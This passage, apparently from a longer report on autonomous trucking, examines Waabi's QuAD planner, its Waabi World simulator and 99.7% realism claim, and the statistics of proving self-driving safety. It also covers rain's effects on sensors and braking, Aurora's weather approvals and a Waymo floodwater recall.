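Biswas and colleagues trained QuAD in two stages. They first trained the occupancy network on scenes in which the true positions of road users were known. They then froze it and trained only the weights wᵢ, using expert driving. The second-stage loss requires the expert's trajectory to receive fewer penalty points than every alternative, by at least a given margin. This margin grows with the distance between the two trajectories and is larger still if the alternative hits something. If the expert slowed down here, and the required margin over moving left is 3 points but the actual margin is 2, the loss is 1. Training then lowers the weight on lost progress and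 raises the weight on small gaps.

QuAD is not strictly end-to-end, because errors in the plan never adjust the perception network. Biswas and colleagues chose this design to keep the occupancy predictions interpretable. If the planning loss could change them, the network might learn to mark empty road as occupied wherever that made the vehicle slow down as a human had. Joint training, as in P3, carries that risk, though a strong enough perception loss should limit it. Waabi wants the Driver to be both trainable as a whole and readable, but in QuAD its researchers gave up some joint training to keep the intermediate outputs readable.

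### The test in Waabi's simulator

For their main experiment, Biswas and colleagues generated about 900 highway scenarios in Waabi's simulator, roughly 700 for training and 200 for testing. They scripted vehicles to cut in, block lanes, merge, or drive unusually slowly or fast. In closed-loop tests, they compared QuAD with several planners, including P3; the Neural Motion Planner; OccFlow, another planner based on occupancy; PlanT, which plans from a list of detected objects; and CIL, which goes straight from sensor data to driving.

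| Planner | Reached its goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| QuAD | 84.7% | 2.1% |
| P3 | 76.3% | 6.8% |
| OccFlow | 60.5% | 30.5% |
| Neural Motion Planner | 51.6% | 14.2% |
| PlanT | 23.7% | 10.0% |
| CIL | 0.0% | 16.3% |

QuAD clearly did best of the learned planners, although its lead over P3 rests on small numbers, roughly four collisions against 13 in about 200 scenarios. OccFlow also plans from predicted occupancy, but it collided more often than any other system, including the black box, which suggests that readable outputs alone don't make a planner safe.

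CIL never reached its goal and made less than a sixth of QuAD's progress. CIL is one small black box, so its poor result is weak evidence about networks trained on the recordings of a large commercial fleet. Waabi's researchers also chose the scenarios and ran all the tests in the company's own simulator, with lidar as the only sensor.

### What the readable outputs guarantee

In QuAD, other road users can affect the choice of trajectory only through the occupancy lookups. The candidate trajectories come from the map and the vehicle's own state, and the remaining costs depend on the trajectory and the map. If the log shows no occupancy in the left lane, the planner had no other information about the van. UniAD lacks this guarantee because its planner relies mostly on hidden features.

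But the occupancy can be wrong. If the network misses a stalled car, the log will show a favorably scored trajectory through apparently empty space. An engineer could tell from this that perception was at fault, but not why. Occupancy also leaves out more context than a modular detector's boxes and labels do, since it doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a trailer.

Developers can give the planner more information than the occupancy, but this weakens the guarantee. *UnsDrive* (Zeng and Song, 2026), a planner for vehicles in mines, uses hidden features of other vehicles and of the scene as well as occupancy. Training penalises trajectories that enter impassable or unobserved ground, which makes the plan more likely to agree with the occupancy but doesn't ensure it. *V2X-WAM* (2026) combines a car's cameras with cameras at the junction. Its network predicts the occupancy that would follow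 from a preliminary plan, then uses that prediction to refine the plan. In the example scenes, the planned paths fit well with the predicted traffic, but a plan and a prediction computed from the same features could agree in this way even if neither influenced the other.

Urtasun wrote in 2024 that Waabi's models create interpretable abstractions and then reason with them. Her description fits a planner that gets all its information about traffic from those abstractions, in which case the Driver has the same guarantee as QuAD. It also fits a planner that receives hidden features too, as in UnsDrive, in which case the guarantee is weaker.

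### Testing whether a plan depends on them

Someone with access to the intermediate outputs could test whether the planner also relies on hidden features by editing those outputs. In the ramp example, an engineer would erase the van from the predicted occupancy, leave the sensor data unchanged and run the planner again. In QuAD, this would lower the cost of moving left from 7.1 to 0.8, below the 5.1 for easing off, and the truck would change lanes. A planner that also received information about the van through hidden features might still ease off.

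The engineer can also add a stopped car to the occupancy, which should make the truck brake, or keep the occupancy fixed and replace the hidden features with those from an empty road, which should change nothing. One scene proves little, so the test needs many scenes in which a particular vehicle mattered. For example, the engineer could erase the car from the occupancy in 1,000 scenes where the truck braked for a single car. If this ends the braking in 980 of them, the plan depends heavily on the readable output. A result of only 300 would mean that the plan mostly doesn't depend on it, unless the truck had some other reason to brake.

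An engineer can use a simulator to distinguish those explanations by also removing the car from the simulated sensor data. If the braking then stops, the car was the cause, and information about it was reaching the planner by a route other than the occupancy. Editing only the occupancy creates a contradiction, because the features still contain the car. The network wasn't trained on that combination and may respond oddly. Small edits, such as moving the car a metre to one side, reduce this problem.

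Such a test would only confirm what QuAD's equations already imply. It would be far more informative for a commercial system with an undisclosed design, and a company could let an outside assessor run the test without publishing the network.

### The move to a Volvo truck

Waabi's road evidence from 2026 concerns generalisation more than interpretability. In June, Waabi announced that it had moved the Driver from the Peterbilt 579, on which it had trained the software, to the Volvo VNL Autonomous, which has different sensors, controls and dimensions. It described the transfer as zero-shot, with no new road data, simulation data or fine-tuning, and said the truck drove on highways and city streets without human intervention from the first mile. According to Trucking Dive, most systems need more engineering, testing and validation for each new type of truck.

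The announcement did not include the number of runs, the mileage or any outside check, or state whether anyone was in the cab. The phrase "without human intervention" suggests that someone was there who could have intervened. *Waabi, Volvo Claim Breakthrough in Scaling Autonomous Trucking* (Roberts, 2026) attributed the claim to both companies, but in the announcement the president of Volvo Autonomous Solutions called the road tests a proof point for the partnership and did not mention retraining.

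Part of the claim is easy to believe for a planner like QuAD, which represents the vehicle by its outline and a model of how it moves. Engineers could enter a new truck's length and steering limits without changing the network. Adapting to different sensors is harder, because the perception network learned from readings taken at particular heights and angles. If the Driver handled different sensors without new data, that is impressive, and detailed results would be most useful for this part of the claim.

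### Dallas to San Antonio without a rehearsal

In September, one of Waabi's test trucks drove about 300 miles from Dallas to San Antonio in roughly four and a half hours. Forbes Italia's *Il camion di questa azienda canadese guida da solo su strade sconosciute* (2026) reported that Waabi had not rehearsed the route in simulation, made trial runs on it or collected new data there. A safety driver sat at the wheel but, according to Urtasun, never took over. MATR's *This Canadian Robotrucker Says Its AI Now Drives Highways Without Advance Training* (2026) quotes her as saying the truck drove "without ever seeing that lane before". In freight, a lane is a route between two places.

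This was a single run, reported by Waabi's chief executive. Three hundred miles without a takeover shows, with 95% confidence, only that the takeover rate is below about one every 100 miles, and a driverless truck would need a far lower rate than that.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the road was. Waabi lists high-definition maps among the Driver's inputs. If the truck had such a map of the route, the software already had the lanes and other fixed features when it set off, even though it had never driven there. The result would still be useful, but narrower than handling an unmapped road.

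Forbes Italia contrasted Waabi with Aurora, which it described as expanding more slowly along familiar routes. A fair comparison would use the same stage of work for both companies. Aurora's six weeks on the Dallas–Laredo route ended with approval for driverless runs. Waabi's run was a first supervised trip, so it shows how soon testing can begin on a new route. The time needed to approve that route for driverless runs remains unknown.

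### From the 2025 target to the current launch plan

In 2024 Urtasun planned to launch fully driverless trucks by 2025, and FreightWaves' *Waabi CEO sees success in simulation* gave the target as the end of 2025. Waabi took the person out of the cab in October 2025, but only on a closed course. The company explained in *From closed course to public roads* (2025) that truck makers' own driverless platforms still lacked the necessary approvals and validation. It had therefore fitted a few development trucks with backup power, computing, steering and braking, and ran them at its test track in Phoenix. By then Aurora had been hauling freight on public highways for several months without needing a driver, although usually with an observer aboard.

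Waabi still attributed the wait to the truck in September 2026. BetaKit's *Waabi COO says company's autonomous trucks are ready for deployment* (2026) reported that chief operating officer Lior Ron said the driving system was ready to deploy "today" and that Volvo had to finish its final validation. He expected Volvo to finish by the end of the year, with deployment in Texas by early 2027 and across the Sun Belt by the end of 2027. A truck with nobody in it needs backup steering and brakes, so his explanation is plausible. But Waabi has not published enough about the Driver's performance for outsiders to judge whether the software was ready too. The June transfer was also only one step toward deployment. Even if the software needed no retraining for the Volvo, validation of the complete truck was still unfinished three months later.

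Customer deliveries began sooner than Ron's forecast might suggest. In October, Volvo (2026) announced that autonomous operation had started in Texas for its first customer, Warp. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026) reported that the trucks were delivering freight directly to third-party facilities. By early December, Waabi's trucks were also carrying materials to a data centre that Crusoe is building in West Texas. BetaKit's *Waabi's autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas* (2026) said this exceeded the September forecast.

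That depends on whether the cabs are empty, which BetaKit does not report. Waabi was already making regular commercial runs in Texas in June 2024, while it was still planning its driverless launch, so paid freight alone doesn't show that it has reached the stage it set for 2025.

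## Waabi World, a simulator offered as proof of safety

Waabi expects to need more than road mileage to prove its trucks safe. In April 2025 Urtasun told Tech Brew that simulation would be "a very big part of the evidence" on whether the Driver is safer than a person. Most of that evidence comes from Waabi World, the simulator in which the company also trains the Driver. Her first argument for simulation is that road miles provide little information about rare events.

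### What a clean road record can show

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, its true death rate is below about 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. This rule gives the 300 million miles needed to support a rate of one death per 100 million miles. A million miles without a death would rule out only rates above about three deaths per million miles, more than 250 times the US average.

Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, to calculate how far a fleet would have to drive. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the required distance was 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or about 275 million miles. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it.

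The answer has barely changed. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), projects a fatality rate of 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). That rate gives 272 million miles. NHTSA's latest figure, in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which gives 294 million. First-half rates are usually lower than full-year rates, so the 2025 figure is the better benchmark.

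Even a safe vehicle could easily fail this test, because a single death spoils the record:

| Vehicle's true death rate | Chance of 272 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Same as the US average | 5% |
| Half the average | 22% |
| A tenth of the average | 74% |

After one death, the fleet would need 431 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would need about 11 billion miles to show reliably that its death rate is 20% below that of human drivers. Claims about more common events require far fewer miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do.

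In *Simulator realism*, Urtasun (2025) applies the argument to trucks. She puts life-threatening accidents at about one per 10 million miles and deaths at one per 100 million. A human-driven truck covers at most 100,000 miles a year, so a fleet of 1,000 would have about one death a year. According to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, she also argues that long-distance trucks on straight highways meet too few dangerous situations by chance to test the system fully, unlike robotaxis on busy streets.

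Kalra and Paddock listed simulation among the methods that could supplement road tests, but warned that safety might remain uncertain even with such methods.

### Rebuilding a recorded scene

In a traditional driving simulator, artists model each tree and van by hand. Waabi (2022) explains that Waabi World instead reconstructs scenes from the camera and lidar recordings of real vehicles. The best public account of how this can work describes a research simulator from Waabi and the University of Toronto, although the commercial product may differ.

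*UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts with one recorded drive. It separates the static background from moving road users and represents each with a three-dimensional grid of learned numbers. For any point in space, a small network turns the nearby numbers into a distance to the closest surface and a description of its appearance. Each car has its own grid, which moves with it, so an engineer can delete the car, change its path or add another.

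To simulate a sensor reading, UniSim traces a ray from the sensor into the scene and samples points along it. Point i gets the weight

wᵢ = αᵢ · (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

where α is a point's opacity and the product is the share of the ray that gets past everything nearer. The simulated lidar distance is Σ wᵢ·tᵢ, where tᵢ is the distance to point i. For example, points at 18, 20 and 22 metres with opacities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9 get weights of 0.05, 0.855 and 0.086. The lidar reading is then about 19.9 metres. For a camera, UniSim uses the same weights to combine the descriptions of appearance, and another network turns the result into pixels. Training adjusts the grids and networks until the simulated readings come close to the recorded ones.

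Views that no sensor recorded are harder to simulate. If the simulated truck changes lanes when the real one didn't, the simulator must render the surrounding cars from new angles. To help fill in a car's unseen side, UniSim learns the shapes of many vehicles together and assumes that a vehicle's left and right sides match.

### How driving software responds to simulated images

Yang and colleagues tested UniSim on 103 eight-second recordings from San Francisco. Its lidar distances had a median error of 10 centimetres. They then trained a vehicle detector on real images and ran it on simulated ones from UniSim and two older methods. The scores below are mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 100:

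| Images given to the detector | Recorded path | Path moved two metres sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 40.9 | No recording |
| UniSim | 40.2 | 37.0 |
| FVS | 36.9 | 30.3 |
| Instant-NGP | 22.6 | 18.1 |

UniSim's simulation-to-reality gap is less than one point on the recorded path, compared with 18 points for the weakest method. The gap grows once the vehicle leaves that path, although some of the increase may come from harder views. The larger gap matters because a closed-loop test takes the vehicle off the recorded path whenever the software makes a different choice from the one recorded.

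The simulated images were also useful for training. A detector trained only on UniSim's versions of the scenes, including some from shifted viewpoints, scored 41.4 on real images, slightly better than a detector trained on the real recordings. Training on both raised the score to 42.9.

But two sets of images can give similar average scores while the software responds to them differently. Yang and colleagues ran a complete modular driving system on real images and then on UniSim's copies of the same scenes. The system's detections on the two sets agreed at 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. The positions it planned for five seconds ahead differed by about 6, apparently in metres. UniSim did better than the other methods on both measures, but six metres is a large difference on a city street.

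They also showed the system driving in closed loop through invented dangers, such as an oncoming car in its lane, but did not compare the results with real driving. They left weather, lighting and road users with moving parts, such as walking pedestrians, to future work. By 2025 Urtasun was saying that Waabi's reconstructions included weather, lighting and ice on the road, but her post gives no separate results for any of these.

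### Reactive traffic and the search for failures

Waabi World runs in closed loop, with other road users reacting to the truck. According to TTNews, Waabi also simulates the truck's momentum, its gear changes and the delays in its onboard computer. At 30 metres per second, the truck travels three more metres before responding if the computer is delayed by a tenth of a second.

Waabi uses AI to search for scenarios that the Driver handles badly. It has not published the method in detail, but an example illustrates the principle. Suppose a car cuts in ahead of the truck, and the search can vary the gap and the car's speed. If a smaller gap brings the truck closer to a collision, the search tries even smaller gaps or slower cars, and spends little time on easy cases.

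The Driver then trains on what the search finds. In Waabi's example of a merge, an untrained driver hits the other vehicle, a partly trained one brakes to let it pass, and a well-trained one speeds up slightly so that neither vehicle has to brake. Many copies of the Driver practise at once and update the same network. Waabi does not report how many failures the search finds or how far training reduces them.

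A list of failures is not a crash rate, because the search deliberately favours hard scenes. To estimate the rate on the road, engineers have to weight each kind of scene by how often it occurs:

crashes per mile = Σ fₖ·pₖ

Here fₖ is the number of times scene k occurs per mile, and pₖ is the chance that the truck crashes in it. Suppose a tight cut-in happens once every 10,000 miles. If the Driver completes 30,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash, the 3/n rule puts p below one in 10,000. Cut-ins would then cause fewer than one crash per 100 million miles. The truck would have to drive 300 million miles on the road to encounter that many cut-ins, whereas a simulator can run them without risk to anyone.

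The list of scenes may be incomplete, and 30,000 small variations on one recording are far weaker evidence of safety than 30,000 separate encounters. Above all, this reasoning depends on the simulated truck responding as the real one would.

Using the same simulator for training and proof can also hide the simulator's errors. The Driver could learn habits that work only because of an error in Waabi World, such as braking later than real tyres allow. Fresh simulated scenes would contain the same error, so testing the Driver on them wouldn't expose the problem, but a comparison with real driving could.

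### Virtual pedestrians on a real track

Waabi uses a real truck in what it calls mixed-reality testing. The Driver steers the truck around a test track while a small version of Waabi World runs on the truck's own computer, according to Urtasun's *The ultimate driving test for AI* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Waabi Self-Driving Trucks Use Augmented Reality to Play Catch-Up* (2025) describes a two-mile track in the Arizona desert.

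A test might simulate a child running out from behind a parked car. The truck's cameras and lidar record an empty track, and within a few milliseconds the onboard simulator adds the car and the child to those readings. The Driver receives the altered data and brakes the real truck, and the simulator updates the child's position and behaviour in response.

Tests like this use the truck's real brakes, tyres and computer, so engineers don't have to trust a model of them. The tests can also repeat a dangerous scene exactly, which is difficult with stunt drivers and dummies. Urtasun wrote in July 2025 that Waabi had used the method for more than two years.

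But the child is still simulated. If real cameras would barely pick out a dark coat at dusk but the simulator draws it slightly too clearly, the truck will pass a test it would have failed on the street. The data from different sensors also has to agree. Urtasun names lidar and cameras among the sensors whose data the simulator changes, but she does not explain whether the virtual child also appears in the radar data that Waabi records. She also does not give the number of tests or the failure rate.

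### The 99.7% realism score

Urtasun accepts that a simulator needs stronger support when it is used as proof of safety. A crude simulator can catch software bugs, but if its results are evidence in a safety case, the Driver has to behave in it as it would on the road. In March 2025 she announced that Waabi had measured how closely the Driver's behavior in Waabi World matches its behavior on the road, and that the simulator had scored 99.7%.

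The measurement relies on paired runs. Waabi takes a recording of a real drive, rebuilds the scene and starts the simulation from a chosen moment. The same release of the Driver then controls the simulated truck, and traffic reacts to it. Afterwards Waabi compares the path of the simulated truck with that of the real one:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

TTNews reports that Waabi runs many thousands of simulations, each lasting about 20 seconds because no simulator can reproduce complicated traffic for long.

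Pairing is a good idea. Urtasun points out that if developers compared only totals, such as the number of hard brakes in simulation and on the road, the totals might match for the wrong reasons. A paired comparison would reveal, for example, that a truck brakes for imaginary pedestrians in the simulator and for harmless scraps of tyre on the highway.

Her post gives scores of 99.0% to 99.8% for five runs, all showing ordinary highway manoeuvres such as taking an exit or changing lanes to let traffic merge. It does not give the number of runs behind the overall score, how Waabi chose them, or the roads, weather and times of day they covered. It also sets no limit on how far the two paths can differ and still count as a match. Urtasun nevertheless calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving.

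The meaning of "relative" is also unclear. Urtasun told TTNews that when a truck travels 30 metres, Waabi can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. This suggests that Waabi divides the error by the distance travelled, since 10 centimetres is about 0.3% of 30 metres. But at highway speed a truck covers 600 metres in a 20-second run, and 0.3% of that is 1.8 metres, or half the width of a lane.

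On this reading, a simulator could fail to reproduce an entire lane change and still score 99.7%. If the real truck moves over one lane (3.7 metres) halfway through the run and the simulated truck stays in its lane, the average gap between them is 1.85 metres, which is 0.3% of 600 metres. Waabi may use a stricter definition, but the published formula does not exclude this reading.

### A rare scene inside a high average

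Averaging over many runs creates a further problem. Imagine 10,000 paired runs, 100 of which involve a wooden pallet lying in the lane at dusk. In each of those 100, the simulated truck detects the pallet 11 seconds into the run and brakes to a stop, while the real truck misses it and drives over it. By the end of the run the two trucks are about 158 metres apart. Averaged over the whole run, the gap is 24 metres, or 4% of the distance the real truck travelled. The other figures here are also invented:

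| Scene | Paired runs | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary highway driving | 9,900 | 0.26% | 99.7% |
| Pallet in the lane | 100 | 4% | 96% |
| All runs | 10,000 | 0.30% | 99.7% |

The simulator is wrong about every pallet, and in the dangerous direction, yet the overall score is 99.7% whether or not pallets are included. Even the separate score of 96% looks respectable. It would be more useful to report, for each kind of scene, how often the real and simulated trucks matched on what matters for safety, such as whether they braked in time.

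That would take a lot of data. If the trucks agreed in all 100 pallet runs, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 3% under the 3/n rule. To get that limit down to one in 1,000, Waabi would need 3,000 paired encounters. If a truck meets a pallet once every 100,000 miles, collecting those encounters on the road would take 300 million miles. Paired runs can therefore validate the simulator fairly quickly for common scenes, but validating it for the rarest ones would take the kind of road mileage that simulation was meant to avoid.

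Waabi could get around this by staging the rare scenes. It could put a real pallet on its track, record the truck's response and compare it with the simulated response. Urtasun dislikes props because they are expensive and don't look like real traffic. That objection is weaker here because Waabi would simulate the prop itself, such as a foam car, and the simulator would only have to reproduce the truck's response to it.

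### Outside criticism and access for regulators

Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Wayve, told TTNews that a 99.7% match was "a strong result" but that its significance was unclear without technical details. He noted that Waabi had shared nothing beyond its blog post. He also argued that simulation may not fully reproduce the spontaneous interactions a vehicle meets on real roads. Shotton isn't neutral, since Wayve competes with Waabi and favours a mix of road and virtual testing, but his complaint about the missing details is correct.

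Urtasun told TTNews that evidence from the simulator would supplement the industry's usual standards. She also challenged other developers to publish their own realism scores. A shared measure would be valuable, but companies would first have to agree on the scenes and the formula. Otherwise a developer could raise its score by including more miles of empty highway.

Regulators could make such a comparison more credible. In a 2022 interview, The Logic asked Urtasun about her earlier suggestion that regulators might find this type of simulation useful, and how it would work. Axios' *A new way to teach robots to drive* (2022) also suggested that governments could use a simulator like Waabi's to judge whether a company's system was safe to deploy. Access to the simulator would help most if the regulator chose the scenes and kept some secret until the test. The regulator would also need road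 or track recordings to compare with the simulated runs. It would learn little about the gap between simulation and reality by running Waabi's own scenarios on Waabi's simulator.

The published evidence on how well Waabi World predicts driving on the road still comes from Waabi and its research partners. Outsiders could test the simulator without seeing its code if Waabi published forecasts before its trucks set out, such as how often they would brake hard on a certain Texas route. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, about 96 events are enough to measure a rate to within 20%. If hard braking happened once every 500 miles, that would take only 48,000 miles. An assessor would also need to compare individual cases because, as Urtasun points out, totals can match for the wrong reasons. Poor forecasts of hard braking would be a strong reason to distrust the simulator's estimates for fatal crashes.

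## Driving in rain for the first time

Driving in rain tests Waabi's claims that its software generalises to new conditions and that its simulator can prepare a truck for them. FreightWaves reported that Urtasun, at an Uber Freight event in April 2025, said the Waabi Driver had handled rain flawlessly the first time it encountered it on the road, even though Waabi had never trained it on wet conditions. The reporter paraphrased the remark and gave no date, distance or rainfall for the drive. It is also unclear whether Urtasun meant that Waabi hadn't trained the system on wet conditions in simulation either.

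### Real rain or simulated rain

Taken literally, the remark means that the system had no earlier exposure to rain, real or simulated. Waabi does make claims that strong. It said that it used no real or simulated data for the move to the Volvo truck.

There are reasons to doubt the literal reading, though. FreightWaves told the rain story straight after describing how the simulator tests rare and stressful situations, which would be odd if the simulator had played no part. Urtasun also tends to use "never seen" for things a truck has never encountered on the road. BrainStation's *Raquel Urtasun is Taking Self-Driving Tech in a New Direction* quotes her as saying that the system can learn to act in such situations by training in simulation. In *AI in the Physical World with Raquel Urtasun and Sven Stroband* (2025), a Web Summit interview, she said that the Driver generalises from very little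 data to things it has never seen, and then that the simulator can expose it to "all corner cases", which would presumably include rain.

The available evidence doesn't establish whether the simulator could produce convincing rain at the time of the drive, though knowing the date would help. Waabi World could recreate weather by 2025, but UniSim did not yet do so in 2023, when Waabi began its partnership with Uber Freight. If the truck first drove in rain around 2023, the simulator may not have been able to recreate rain convincingly, although early press accounts of Waabi World already mentioned fog.

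If Waabi used no wet data of any kind, the drive is evidence that what the network had learned about vehicles and lanes on dry roads carried over to sensor readings altered by water. If Waabi did use simulated rain, the drive is evidence that the simulation was realistic enough to be useful. Both would be good results, but only the first would be zero-shot in the sense that Waabi used for the Volvo. Alternatively, a light shower may change the readings so little that most software trained in dry weather would still work.

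Waabi could separate these explanations by training two copies of the Driver, one with simulated rain and one without, and testing both on the same recordings of real rain. If the copy trained with simulated rain missed 15 vehicles in 1,000 scenes and the other missed 40, the simulated rain was helping, but if the other missed only 16, it was hardly needed.

One good drive is weak evidence of safety under any of these interpretations. By the 3/n rule, 100 rainy miles without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about three per 100 miles. To lower that limit to one per 10,000 miles, a fleet would need 30,000 rainy miles without a failure. If it rains during 8% of the fleet's driving, the fleet would have to drive 375,000 miles in total, and many of the rainy miles would be in drizzle.

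### What rain does to cameras, lidar and radar

A drop on a camera lens blurs a patch of the image until a wiper or an air jet clears it. Falling rain lowers the contrast of distant objects. At night a wet road reflects light, so every pair of tail lights may appear twice, and the glare can hide lane markings.

Lidar loses range because drops absorb and scatter its light on the way out and again on the way back. For a target larger than the beam, the strength of the echo from distance R follows

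P(R) ∝ e^(−2αR) / R²

where α measures how quickly the air weakens the beam. Suppose a lidar can just detect a dark car at 300 metres in perfectly clear air. With α at 0.002 per metre, a plausible value for heavy rain, the echo falls to the same strength at about 200 metres. In dense fog, with α at 0.02, it does so at about 70 metres.

Water can also reflect lidar pulses. On a highway, much of it is spray that tyres throw up from the road, forming a cloud behind each truck. Pulses that bounce off this cloud can produce a cluster of points that looks like a solid object. If the software treats the cluster as an obstacle, the car brakes unnecessarily. Training the software to ignore such clusters may cause it to miss a motorcycle inside one.

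Radar works better in fog and rain. A car radar's waves are about four millimetres long, far larger than fog droplets, so fog hardly affects them. Heavy rain does weaken the signal, but radar can often still detect a vehicle that a camera has lost. However, radar gives a much coarser picture, so a truck that relies on it in a storm can locate traffic only roughly and cannot detect lane markings or the colour of a traffic light.

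### Grip and stopping distance

Rain also changes what the truck can physically do. The hardest braking the tyres allow is μg, where μ is their friction coefficient and g is 9.81 metres per second squared, so the braking part of the stopping distance becomes

d = v² / (2μg)

At 29 metres per second, about 65 mph, typical values for dry and wet roads give:

| Road | μ | Braking distance | With half a second of delay |
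|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 61 m | 76 m |
| Wet | 0.4 | 107 m | 122 m |

To stop within the dry braking distance on the wet road, the vehicle would have to slow to 49 mph. In heavy rain, the lidar in the example above still reaches far enough, because its 200-metre range exceeds the 122 metres the vehicle needs to stop. In the dense fog, its range is too short even for stopping on a dry road.

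These figures suit a car better than a loaded truck. Mass cancels out of the formula, but truck tyres usually grip less well, air brakes take time to build up pressure, and the brakes may reach their limit before the tyres do. A truck that can decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared needs 105 metres to stop from this speed on a dry road, not counting any delay.

Cameras and lidar do not measure grip directly. Software can estimate it from how much the wheels slip, but usually only once the vehicle brakes or accelerates fairly hard. A system could therefore recognise every vehicle through the rain and still follow too closely because its following distance is calculated for a dry road, and a stopping rule proven safe under the same assumption would fail too.

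An uneventful trip is almost no evidence that a self-driving truck has the right value for the road's friction coefficient. Gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared needs a coefficient of only about 0.1, which even a very wet road provides. Waabi's truck could have had the wrong value throughout its first rainy drive and still finished without incident.

### Training on simulated weather and testing in the real thing

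Researchers outside the companies have tested whether simulated weather prepares software for real weather, mostly for the narrower task of recognising what is in a scene. In *Rain Rendering for Evaluating and Improving Robustness to Bad Weather* (2021), Maxime Tremblay and colleagues added rain to street images from three public driving datasets, KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes, partly by simulating individual drops and the light passing through them. Object detection got about 15% worse on the rainy images, and segmentation, which labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on, got 60% worse. Further training on the artificial rain improved detection by 21% and segmentation by 37%, but distance estimation by only 8%.

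Martin Hahner and colleagues did something similar for lidar in fog the same year. They took lidar recordings made in clear weather and calculated what each pulse would have returned in fog. For a car 60 metres away in the dense fog from the earlier example, the echo falls to e^(−2.4), or 9% of its strength in clear air. Fog close to the sensor also produces an echo, and if that echo is stronger than the car's, the simulator replaces the point on the car with a false point a few metres from the sensor.

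The method is attractive because the cars in the recording have not moved, so the labels people made for the clear version still apply. Hahner and colleagues found that detectors trained on the altered recordings did better on lidar data from real fog than detectors trained only on clear weather. In 2022 the group added snowflakes and wet ground, which reflects much of a lidar pulse away from the sensor. This training also improved detection in real snowfall, without making it worse in clear weather.

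These results make it quite plausible that simulated rain could have helped Waabi's truck. They also show that ordinary detectors perform worse when the weather changes, which makes the claim more surprising if it literally means no wet data at all. But the experiments tested only perception. No vehicle used the detections to drive, and nobody simulated longer stopping distances or other drivers slowing down. Even if a vehicle detects a car in fog, it may brake too late if its planner still uses a stopping distance of 61 metres.

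Newer simulators generate weather with a neural network instead of calculating it drop by drop. The Decoder reports that Waymo's world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, uses what it has learned from ordinary video to generate matching camera and lidar data. It can produce scenes that Waymo's fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado, snow on a tropical road or a flooded residential street. The simulated lidar data is hard to check, because video shows what a flooded street looks like but contains no lidar readings, and a fleet that has never driven on such a street has no readings of its own for comparison.

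### Aurora's approval for rain

Aurora's driverless trucks did not drive in rain for most of their first year. They began operating in April 2025 with approval for clear weather only, and Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says that bad weather of all kinds constrained driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time that year.

The 40% figure includes wind and fog, and a truck needs acceptable weather along its whole route, so the figure doesn't mean it was raining in Texas 40% of the time. If a route had five stretches, each with an independent 10% chance of bad weather, 41% of trips would meet bad weather somewhere. This is only a rough guide, because weather on neighbouring stretches is not independent, but it explains how weather could keep the trucks parked so often in a fairly dry state.

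The letter attributes the February 2026 approval for rain, fog and heavy wind to a new software release and does not describe the tests. It gives no rainfall limit, number of rainy miles or failure rate. By then, Aurora's trucks had covered more than 4.5 million commercial miles, with a human operator responsible for all but about 250,000 of them. Those supervised trips could have included plenty of driving in rain, but Aurora doesn't say how much.

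The approval also had an upper limit on how heavy the rain could be. In May, Aurora wrote that its next software release would include validation for "more severe rain". It was testing new hardware with better sensor cleaning too, which matters because a better network cannot recover what a dirty lens blocks.

Waabi and Aurora reported different achievements, so their announcements don't show that Waabi's software was ahead. Waabi reported that its software drove well in rain at the first attempt, but the company had not yet run a truck on public roads without a person in the cab. Aurora, which needed most of a year, was deciding whether to let its software take full responsibility, and had a strong commercial reason to approve it as soon as possible. Its trucks may well have driven acceptably in rain long before that approval. The missing test results are still a real weakness in Aurora's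 announcement, especially from a company that calls its approach verifiable.

### Waymo's cars and floodwater

Waymo's vehicles can drive in heavy rain, the Miami Herald reported, but the company may pause service when the rain is intense or flash floods are possible. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reported that an empty Waymo car in San Antonio entered a flooded lane and ended up in a creek, which was probably the same incident.

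Waymo recalled the software in all 3,791 affected vehicles. According to its report, the software slowed the vehicles for such water on higher-speed roads but did not stop them. As after the Tempe crash, a readable record helped locate the fault. The car had detected the water, so the failure was in its response. The report does not explain why the software kept the car moving.

Detecting water is much easier than judging its depth. Water five centimetres deep looks similar to water 50 centimetres deep, and about 30 centimetres of fast-moving water can carry away a small car. A detailed map could help, because still water is level. If the edge of the water meets the road at a mapped height of 12.4 metres, and the lowest point of the lane is at 12.0 metres, the water there is 40 centimetres deep. This method fails if the water is flowing or has washed the road away. The recall report mentions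 changes to Waymo's maps, but only as part of a way to keep cars out of risky places.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating domain on the day of the accident, using weather controls and maps to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. In a statement quoted by Traffic Technology Today, it said it was working on further software safeguards.

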